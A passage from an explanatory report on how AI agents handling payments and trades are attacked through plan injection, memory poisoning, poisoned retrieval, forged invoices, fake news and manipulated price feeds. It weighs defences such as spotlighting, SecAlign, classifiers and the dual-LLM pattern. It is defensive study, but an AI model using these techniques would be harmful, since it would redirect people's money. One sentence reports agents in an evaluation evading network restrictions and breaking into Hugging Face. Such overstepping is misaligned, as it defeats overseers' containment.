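Some agents keep no history between sessions but write a plan at the start of a task and consult it as they work. Agent-E, which operates a web browser, has one model that plans and another that clicks and types. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, use the term "plan injection" for inserting false steps into such a plan.

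An unrelated step, such as sending the user's address to a website during a search for recipes, usually failed because the planner checked it against the user's request. A chain of plausible steps worked more often. The altered plan might have the agent find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to the attacker's site. With defences against prompt injection switched on, such chains succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts on Agent-E. They reached 63 per cent on Browser-use, an agent without a separate planner, where the researchers altered the stored history instead. For Northwind, a similar chain might add a step to confirm the supplier's bank details on a page the attacker controls.

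The success rate also depended on what the model could check. Injections that fitted the user's task changed Agent-E's answers to questions of opinion 94.7 per cent of the time, but its answers to factual questions only 18.7 per cent. A model may already know which country has the largest population, but it doesn't know Northwind's account number, so its resistance to factual errors probably wouldn't help it reject a false one.

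The tests used GPT-4o as the main model, and the researchers edited the plan or history themselves. They argue that attackers could sometimes get the same access because many agents keep their context on the user's device or with an outside service. They cite the example of a publicly accessible database at the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat histories and access keys.

### Planting memories through ordinary queries

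Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied the step that CrAIBench leaves out. Their attack, MINJA, needs no access to the database, but it assumes that the attacker can use the agent like any other customer and that the agent keeps one memory for all its users. When a query arrives, the agent retrieves the three to five past records with the most similar queries and uses them as worked examples.

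In one medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds an explanation that A's data is now under patient B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning and looks up B, and the software saves the query and the reasoning together. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the explanation. The earlier false records serve as examples, so the agent fills in the missing step by itself. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a real user asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and makes the same substitution.

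Across agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning 98.2 per cent of the time on average, and victims' later questions produced it 76.8 per cent of the time. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57 per cent for one set of hospital records to 98.9 per cent for a shopping agent, which the attack steered towards a product other than the one requested.

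The memories in these tests were small, starting with four genuine records or none and usually receiving 15 attack queries mixed with 50 harmless ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one hospital database but stayed above 80 per cent on the other and in the shop. More harmless queries therefore give some protection, but not reliably.

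A company that doesn't share its agent's memory with outsiders would not be exposed in quite this way, because a stranger couldn't submit queries. It would be exposed if it let suppliers ask the same agent about the status of their invoices and saved those conversations in the same memory as its own. An attacker could then ask about Northwind several times and teach the agent to associate the name with another account.

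### Tests on models from 2026

Several newer studies follow a planted memory from storage to action, though they don't repeat CrAIBench itself. Yang and colleagues added an attacker's text once, to the result of a single tool call, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They used AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model. Five memory systems did their own storing and retrieving. The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted is a product of two rates:

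$$P(\text{acts}) = P(\text{retrieves}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{retrieves})$$

The first four columns of figures in the table are for simple attack text, and the last is for text that another model had refined through repeated trials.

| Memory system | Stored in some form | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
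| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

Storing the attacker's text was easy in four of the five systems, but the systems differed more at retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts, which did not include that text.

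With simple text, the attack worked 21 to 25 per cent of the time in the session where the agent first read it, and less often in later tasks, for every system. In CrAIBench, the order was reversed. With refined text, the attack worked more often in later tasks in all five systems, but the refining process had selected for that result. Whether memory strengthens or weakens an attack therefore seems to depend on the memory system and on how the attacker writes the text.

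When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the agent followed the attacker in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But in Memora, the system with the highest rate, the attack succeeded in at least one later task in 45 per cent of runs. A single success may be enough to cause a loss if the agent makes irreversible payments.

Other results are less reassuring. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to make assistants save false memories about their users. This worked up to 99.8 per cent of the time on GPT-5.5. When an assistant retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. The attacks and assistants differ from those in MemoryDojo, so the rates aren't directly comparable. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026)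 found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks.

Filtering memories before the software saves them has limits too. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found these filters fairly effective against plainly false entries but much weaker against entries that do harm only in combination or when a later request triggers them. One note might say that Northwind's old account closes in December, and another might list a new account for the supplier. Neither would look dangerous alone, but a request to pay Northwind could retrieve both.

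In MemoryDojo's mixed tasks, planted text had more effect in the domain it was written for than elsewhere, so an average over all later tasks can hide how well an attack works in its target domain. A false note about Northwind can go unused through hundreds of other jobs and still help the attacker if the search returns it when somebody asks the agent to pay Northwind.

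## How do documents, tool outputs and price feeds change what an agent does?

A planted memory has to be stored and later retrieved before it can redirect a payment, but documents, tool replies and price feeds can change a transaction in the same session that the agent reads them. They do this in three ways, and a defence against one may not stop the other two.

### Commands, values and facts

- A command tells the agent what to do. For example, the Northwind invoice contains a hidden line ordering the agent to send the money to another account.
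- A false value fills in a detail of something the user really did request. The forged invoice has no hidden text, only the attacker's account number where Northwind's should be.
- A false fact changes the agent's reasons for acting. A price tool reports that ether (ETH) is worth $2,000 when the market price is $2,500, and the agent sells at $2,000.

If a model ignored every instruction it found in external data, the first attack would fail, but the other two would still work. The second would work because the agent needs an account number and the invoice supplies one. The third would work because selling at $2,000 is sensible if ether is worth $2,000. Software has to compare the account number with a record that the attacker can't write to, and check the price against a second, independent source, to catch these attacks.

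Real documents can combine these effects. A letter asking customers to use a new bank account contains both a value and a request, and accounts departments receive many genuine letters of this kind.

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests financial agents mainly against commands and persuasion, using 31 simulated workflows in areas such as lending, insurance and payments. Each workflow had a database that the agent could change, so software could check whether a forbidden action had taken place. The 856 attack prompts used eight techniques, including overriding instructions, role play and impersonating someone in authority. Average attack success ranged from 6.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50 per cent for Qwen3-Max. In the payment workflows, the rates for these two models were 8.9 and 41.1 per cent respectively.

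These rates measure how often someone can persuade an agent to break a rule, not how often it pays an ordinary-looking invoice with the wrong account number. However, *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system tested on the same benchmark, sorts the attacks into families that include parameter injection and document fabrication, so some of the prompts probably also contain false values.

### How a poisoned document reaches the answer

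A company with thousands of invoices and contracts can't put them all in the prompt. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which selects a few passages for each task:

1. Software splits the documents into passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When the agent searches, the software turns the query into a vector too.
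4. It scores every passage against the query and keeps the $k$ highest.
5. It adds those passages to the context, and the language model uses them to answer.

A common score is the cosine of the angle between the query vector $q$ and the passage vector $d$:

$$s(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The formula does not account for who wrote the passage or whether it is true. An attacker's passage therefore has to score well enough to reach the top $k$ and then lead the model to the false answer. As with memory, the overall success rate is the product of the success rates of these two steps.

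Zou, Geng and colleagues set out these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) and wrote a separate piece of text to meet each. In the simplest version, the first piece was the target question itself, which scores high when matched against that question. The second was a short passage, written by another language model, that supported the false answer. Five such texts per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time. The attacker has to guess the question in advance, but this is easy for an accounts agent because someone will eventually need Northwind's account number.

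*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) made the attack more selective by tying it to a trigger phrase. The researchers optimised the phrase so that any query containing it produced a vector close to the poisoned records and far from everything else. In tests on driving, question-answering and medical-records agents, attack success averaged at least 80 per cent with less than 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned, and the agents behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent. An attacker would find it hard to get an odd phrase into an employee's request, but may not need one, because the name "Northwind" already appears in requests about that supplier and in few others.

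Both attacks require a way to add records to the collection. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied a more open source, a news feed that picks up public posts. An accounts mailbox is about as open. In their tests, one false report changed the agent's decision in all twelve configurations, even with up to 240 other headlines in the feed.

This result concerns only the second condition, because the software put every headline in the prompt, including the false report. The other headlines were general market commentary, repeated from a pool of twelve. Wang and Saxena leave open what happens when a genuine report about the same company contradicts the false one. That case is more relevant to Northwind, whose agent may find both a forged invoice and a real one. False reports written about one stock changed the tested agent's decisions about another only 7 per cent of the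 time.

### Channels peculiar to finance

Invoices are the most familiar channel, and malicious ones mainly give a false account, amount or currency. A PDF can also contain text that the agent's software extracts but that is invisible on the page, so an employee who opens the file may see nothing wrong. Product descriptions can steer a purchase in a similar way.

Token names are a less obvious risk. Whoever creates a token chooses its name and symbol, and blockchains generally don't require these to be unique. An attacker can give a worthless token the name of a well-known stablecoin, so an agent that picks tokens by name may buy the wrong one. To identify a token reliably, an agent needs the address of its contract, the program that keeps its balances. Mao and colleagues point out that token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos can also carry commands. A stranger can put a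 command in the company's own records by sending it a tiny payment with a memo, which an agent will read when it reviews the transaction history.

Some agents vote in online organisations that manage shared funds on a blockchain. Members discuss a proposal in forum posts, but if the proposal passes, the blockchain runs the code attached to it. An agent that reads only the post can vote for a transfer that the post doesn't mention.

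Trading tools supply quotes and often prepare the transaction. Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised tool can report incorrect prices or execute something other than what the agent requested. In the second case, the agent's reasoning may be sound, so inspecting it won't reveal the problem.

News and social media can reach many traders at once. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

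### How trading agents respond to false news

Wang and Saxena tested this channel with a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini. For each stock, the agent received prices, technical indicators and news, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded its decision without an attack, added one piece of text and counted any change in the action or quantity. The test covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions.

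Planted commands changed 14 per cent of decisions, while fabricated information changed 62 per cent. One of the four families of commands could not work as intended because the agent had no tools. Leaving that family out raises the figure for commands to 16 per cent. Repeating the test without an attack changed none of 150 decisions, which rules out randomness in the model as the cause.

Two reports worked every time on every stock. One said that the authorities had arrested the chief executive overnight, and the other said that the finance chief had resigned after admitting that the company inflated its revenue. Removing either the named source or the sense of urgency from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero, though the researchers tried each wording only five times on a single stock. Genuine breaking news has the same features, so a filter that blocked reports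 with them would also hide real events from the agent.

A changed decision is weak evidence that an attack succeeded, because an agent that trades on news ought to react to the arrest of a chief executive, and the count includes changes in any direction. In a separate set of tests with reports of specific events, however, 87 per cent of the changed decisions went the way the attacker intended.

The financial effect was less clear, because the attacker could choose the direction of the trades but not how the market moved. In a two-month simulation with $10,000 of the owner's capital and $10,000 borrowed, a single false report left the account on average $30 or $125 better off than without an attack, depending on whether the report was good or bad news. A sustained campaign of bad news cost the account $309 on average. A sustained campaign of good news left it $1,309 ahead, mostly because one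 stock rose sharply, but with larger falls along the way.

Newer models can make the same mistake. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash a stock position and one fake headline. All three sold the entire position, and did so again after reading the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both established where a news item came from and compared it with other sources. The same two people conducted both studies, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

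By contrast, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark that used real headlines, found that they had no clear effect on selling. Agents sold 31.4 per cent of the stocks they held that had bad news. With the headlines hidden, they still sold 31.2 per cent of those stocks, apparently in response to prices. In matched runs, the sell rate was 1.3 percentage points higher with headlines, with an uncertainty range from -1.7 to +4.5.

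The two findings are compatible if agents mostly ignore routine bad news and react strongly to sensational news. Agents would still be exposed, because an attacker can write sensational news.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how news affected agents' returns by replaying one October of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. Each agent started with $5,000. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81 per cent without news and 11.59 per cent with real news. With coordinated fake news it earned 5.26 per cent, less than with no news, even though the prices it saw were genuine.

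A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83 per cent under the fake news. In Yan and colleagues' other experiments, the same type of agent earned only 0.91 or 0.99 per cent without any attack. These results don't support their claims that the agent performed close to normal under the fake news and that the fixed sequence limited the damage. The simulation also ignored trading fees and covered a single month, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

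### How a price feed is produced

A program on a blockchain can't look up a price on the web, so a service called an oracle has to supply it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a committee of servers fetches the price independently, possibly from different sources. The oracle then combines the answers and can discard outliers. It may publish the price on a schedule or whenever a program asks. An agent can read such a feed or get a price from an ordinary web service, but either price can be wrong.

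A feed's latest price can lag behind the market even when everything works, because the feed may save costs by publishing only when the market has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. If the publisher's servers fail during a market crash, the gap can become large.

The price may also be accurate but manipulated. Many exchanges on blockchains trade through pools that hold two tokens and set the price by a formula. In the most common type, the quantities $x$ and $y$ satisfy

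$$x \cdot y = k$$

where trades leave $k$ unchanged apart from fees, and the price of the first token is $y/x$. Take a pool with 100 ETH and $250,000 in stablecoins, which gives a price of $2,500. An attacker who sells the pool about 11.8 ETH leaves it with 111.8 ETH and $223,607, and the price is now $2,000. The attacker receives $26,393 for ether worth $29,508, a cost of about $3,100. If they can buy the ether back before anyone else trades, they recover most of that. In a pool 100 times larger, the same move would cost 100 times as much, so prices from small pools are the easiest to distort.

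Finally, the tool that reads a price feed may return the wrong price even when the feed is correct. A bug can misplace a decimal point or return the price of a different token with the same symbol. An attacker who controls the tool can make it return any number.

### Signatures, several sources and deviation limits

The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic doesn't sign the data it carries. As Allen and colleagues explain, someone who receives a web page can't prove to a third party that the website sent it. So if a tool fetches a price from a website and passes it on, the agent's software has no proof that the website sent that number.

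A signed feed fixes this, because changing $2,500 to $2,000 makes the publisher's signature invalid. The publisher should also sign the timestamp, and the software should reject prices that are too old, because yesterday's price still has a valid signature today. The software also has to take the price directly from the signed data, not from the model's output.

But the signature proves only who published the price. If the publisher read it from the distorted pool, the signed price is $2,000 and the signature is still valid. Allen and colleagues point out that oracles in general can establish that data came from a particular source, and that a reputable source is some evidence of accuracy, but that the data can still be wrong.

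Taking the median price from several sources limits the effect of one bad source. If three sources report $2,000, $2,500 and $2,505, the median is $2,500. This works only if the sources are independent. Three websites that copy their price from one small pool will all report the same wrong number if the pool's price is wrong. In Wang and Saxena's tests, text written by a single attacker but presenting a false conclusion as the shared view of several sources changed 62 per cent of decisions.

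Software can also refuse any trade whose price is too far from a reference. If $p$ is the offered price, $r$ the reference and $D$ the limit, it requires

$$\frac{|p-r|}{r} \le D$$

A tight limit gives better protection but blocks more legitimate trades. During a real crash, a reference price that updates slowly can make fair offers look wrong just when the owner most wants to sell.

### Selling ETH at a false price

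Suppose the company also owns 10 ETH and asks its agent to sell them at the market price. The market price is $2,500 per ETH, but the agent's price tool returns $2,000. A buyer offers $2,000 per ETH, and the agent accepts because the offer matches the tool's price. The company receives $20,000 for ETH worth $25,000.

The agent did what its owner asked, and nobody injected an instruction, so a detector that searches the context for commands would find only a number. A list of approved recipients might not help either, because the buyer could be trading through an exchange that the company uses every week.

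A 2 per cent deviation limit would block this sale if the software had a correct reference price, because the offer is 20 per cent below the true price. An attacker could still offer $2,450 and stay within the limit, but the loss on the sale would be at most $500. However, if the reference price came from the same faulty tool, the offer would match it exactly and the sale would go through.

In a similar test with stocks, Yan and colleagues replaced the server that supplied an agent's prices and news with one they controlled. It behaved normally until a chosen date, then reported that Microsoft had fallen 61 per cent to $200 and Apple 60 per cent to $100. The agent treated the fall as a bargain and spent 78 per cent of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. They cost $1,900 at the false prices and would have cost about $4,800 before the invented crash. The next day the server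 reported a recovery and the agent sold everything. A day later it chose not to trade because it wrongly assumed it still held the Apple shares.

An agent can also receive false information about its own account. In another test, Yan and colleagues altered the software that reported the agent's holdings. This takes more access than the Northwind attacker has, though a faulty tool could have the same effect. At every step, the software reported that the agent with the fixed sequence of steps still held a stock, so the agent kept selling. The simulated broker let it sell shares it didn't own, the market rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82. A separate log held the correct positions throughout, but the agent never read it.

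## Will a better model ignore the injected text?

The false price in the ether sale contained no instruction that the model could have ignored. Most work on making models more resistant to injection starts with an easier case, a command hidden in an invoice or web page. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model not to follow commands in marked text, or have a second model screen the text before the agent acts on it.

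### Marking outside text

Spotlighting is a family of marking techniques from Microsoft. In the simplest version, software puts a delimiter, such as an unusual string of characters, before and after the outside text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between the delimiters. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can write it into an invoice so that the text after it appears to be outside the marked passage. To prevent this, a second version puts a special character between all the words of the passage. A third encodes the whole passage, which the model has to decode as it reads.

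Spotlighting changes only the prompt, so a company can use it with a model it doesn't own. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines it with hardened system prompts and a product called Prompt Shields. Spotlighting depends on the model giving the mark more weight than the wording of the text, which is doubtful because Ye and colleagues found that role tags, a similar kind of mark, hardly changed how models represented a passage internally.

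### Training the model to respect the marks

StruQ, short for "structured queries", adds training. Software puts the user's request and the outside data in separate sections marked by reserved delimiters, and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Developers then train the model on ordinary tasks in which some of the data sections contain an extra instruction. In those examples, the correct answer responds only to the user's request.

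SecAlign gives the model two answers to each such example: a preferred answer $y_w$ that does the user's task, and a rejected answer $y_l$ that obeys the injection. Training then reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the context, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the starting model.

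Both methods change the model itself, so only someone who can train it can use them. They also assume that what the model learns from the training attacks will carry over to new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants found successful attacks on all 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B.

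### Screening with a second model

A developer can leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier that reads each document or tool reply and flags anything that looks like an injection. Anthropic calls its versions "probes" in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026. In some products, Anthropic also offers "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

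Screening relies on malicious text looking different from ordinary text, but planted memories often look ordinary. It also produces false alarms. If one email in 1,000 is malicious, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless emails will raise about ten false alarms for each attack it catches.

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat two layers independently. If each layer missed 5 per cent of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 0.25 per cent would get past both. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and others, notes that an attacker can tune one part of a message against the model and another against the classifier.

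### How current models perform

An attack success rate depends on the task, the number of attempts and whether the attackers could adapt. Dziemian and colleagues point out that published defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero, have done much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

Anthropic's first test used 1,130 fixed attacks from a later competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, whose possible harms included unintended financial transactions. Its coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against its own trained attacker, GPT-Red, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). PromptArmor, a security company, tested the newest models in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond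 portfolio. Anthropic's Claude figures in this table are for models without probes or auto mode.

| Test | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fixed attacks, 28 scenarios | 1, then 15 | No | Claude Opus 5: 0.2%, then 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| Anthropic, coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Yes, on the same scenarios with earlier models | Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
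| Anthropic, computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Yes, on the test scenarios | Opus 5: 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Anthropic, web browsing, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | Yes, professional testers | Opus 5: 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| OpenAI, direct injections by GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | Yes, but OpenAI also trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% |
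| PromptArmor, office tasks | Presumably 5 per case | Attacks generated from known real ones | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%. GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%. Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0%. Opus 5: 10.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.05 to 33.3 per cent. The lowest comes from an attacker whose methods were used to train the model, so it mainly shows that the training worked against that attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models already score too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress.

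Attack success rates also vary between settings. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, followed the injected instructions in 0.45 per cent of attempts in the coding test but 29.7 per cent in the browser test. VentureBeat found a similar spread for the earlier Opus 4.8, and noted that other developers don't report their rates by setting. A company can't assume that a model with a good coding score will resist a forged invoice.

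With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights this result, but the test covered only 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of real tasks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios.

Commercial interests may affect some of these comparisons. Anthropic's models did best in its comparison with other developers, while PromptArmor, which benefits if companies worry about attacks, ranks both Gemini 4 models and GPT-6 Astra ahead of Opus 5. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November, has the same rate as Opus 5 in PromptArmor's benchmark, so that benchmark provides no evidence that newer Claude models are safer.

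Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that tested models from 2025, so its attack success rates, from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are out of date. The set-up is still informative. The 464 participants could watch how a model responded and revise their attacks, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. For the Northwind payment, that reply might tell the employee only that the agent had paid the invoice.

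### What a low rate means over many attempts

PYMNTS described a 1 per cent success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each injection attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts give an attacker a $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, chance of at least one success. The attacker needs only one, and sending an email costs almost nothing. Even at a success rate of 0.05 per cent, 1,000 attempts would give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success.

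Real attempts are not fully independent, but we can compare the formula with published results. These include older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
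| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, most of all in the last. Opus 5's rate in the computer-use test corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and all of them came from one scenario. In that scenario the attacker succeeded about 7.5 per cent of the time, and in the other 13 never. When $p$ varies like this, putting its average into the formula gives too high an answer:

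$$E\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-\left(1-E[p]\right)^n$$

The same happens when an attacker keeps sending one invoice to one agent, because an agent that ignored it the first time will probably ignore it again. But the company doesn't know in advance whether its accounts agent resembles the 13 resistant scenarios or the weak one. If each attempt had a 7.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

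The formula can also understate the risk if attackers learn from their failures. In the competition, total successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group neither ran out of working attacks nor became much more efficient. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. If a company notices the third forged invoice and blocks the sender, it limits $n$, at least until the attacker finds another address.

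Whether attempts are independent matters much less to a criminal who targets many companies, because the average number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate either way. At a success rate of 0.05 per cent, 10,000 forged invoices would produce five payments on average, or $24,000 if each was for $4,800.

### Why a false fact is harder to train against

When an invoice contains a hidden command, the preferred answer in training is clearly to do the user's task and ignore the command. The model can learn this as a rule about where instructions may come from. No similar rule works for facts, because the agent needs facts from the invoice to pay it.

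Suppose a forged Northwind invoice differs from a genuine one only in the account number, and the agent has no other record of the supplier. Nothing in the context $x$ shows which account is right. In SecAlign's terms, paying the account on the invoice is the preferred answer $y_w$ if the invoice is genuine and the rejected answer $y_l$ if it is forged. If one such invoice in 1,000 is forged, a model that always pays will send money to an attacker once in every 1,000 invoices, and a model that never pays will refuse the other 999, which are genuine. Further training can move the model between these extremes, but it can't provide the missing information.

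Most forgeries are less perfect, and training can teach a model to notice an unfamiliar sender or an account that differs from last month's, and to ask the employee before paying. But a careful attacker can remove many of these signs, and real suppliers sometimes change banks. Wang and Saxena's results for trading agents are consistent with this, since fabricated information changed far more decisions than planted commands did.

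Even the rule about commands has exceptions. An invoice may include instructions to pay by a certain date in a certain currency, and the employee wants the agent to follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise notes that software agents often have to follow instructions in technical documentation. It adds that false values, such as a forged account number, would still get past a model that separated instructions from data perfectly.

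### Should the agent's owner trust the model?

Patlan and colleagues hope that training can make models "fiduciarily responsible", so that an agent handles its owner's money with a professional's care. Recent progress gives some support to this hope. Opus 5's rate in the coding test was 0.56 per cent, against 7.03 per cent for its predecessor. An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's models kept their general abilities and didn't refuse more legitimate requests. In CrAIBench, training also reduced the success of planted memories far more than a security prompt did, although on a narrow set of tasks.

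A trained model can also recognise problems that nobody wrote a rule for. It might notice that Northwind, which normally supplies paper, has invoiced for legal services. Human accountants make mistakes too, so a company that can recover the money or afford the loss might reasonably accept a small error rate from an agent.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a potentially hostile program, and having separate software check every action against an explicit policy. Its authors accept that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, but they don't want security to depend on it, because a model can misread an ambiguous request or behave differently after a small change in its input. They also conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions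 from data. Nobody has proved this, though The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Ordinary software can fail too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fernandes, Jha and their co-authors discuss this incident as an objection to their own view. They reply that the restrictions had gaps, since the shared service could make outside requests for the agents, and that the failure doesn't show that containment is impossible. They also acknowledge that writing a policy that captures what the user wants is still an open problem.

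That problem is easier to solve for the Northwind payment than for a general-purpose agent. A better model will be better at judging whether an invoice looks suspicious, but checking the account number against the one the company has on file takes a single comparison, which ordinary software can make without reading the invoice's text. Since the company can't reverse the payment, it has little reason to leave that comparison to a model, even one that gets it wrong only once in 2,000 attempts.

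## How can the plan be fixed before untrusted text is read?

Checking an account number against the company's records protects one detail of one payment. An agent with a mailbox, a file store and a payment tool can do many other things that an attacker might want, and nobody can write a separate check for each. A more general defence is to have the agent decide which tools to use before it reads anything a stranger could have written.

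### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the software developer who gave prompt injection its name, proposed an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It has three parts:

- A privileged model receives the user's request and can ask for tools, but never sees untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

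The controller stores each tool result under a name and gives the privileged model only the name. For the Northwind payment, the privileged model requests the December invoice, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `VAR1`. The privileged model then requests the account number in `VAR1`. The controller gives the invoice to the quarantined model and stores the output as `VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model requests a transfer of $4,800 to `VAR2`, and the controller fills in the account number when it runs the transfer.

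Suppose the invoice contains a hidden command to make a second transfer. The quarantined model may follow the command, but it has no tool for moving money. The privileged model, which has that tool, never reads the command. Blocking this attack therefore doesn't depend on how well either model resists injections.

Willison allowed one exception, for tasks where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also assumes that the user's request is safe, but an attacker could persuade the employee to paste malicious text into it.

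### The values can still be false

Willison's design protects a program's control flow, which is the actions it takes and their order, but not its data flow, which is the values those actions use. An attacker can't add a transfer to the plan, but the one transfer already in it goes to whatever account number the quarantined model returns, so a forged invoice containing the attacker's account number can redirect the payment.

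Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker can edit the notes, they can replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will send them the document while following the user's plan exactly.

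### CaMeL and the Northwind payment

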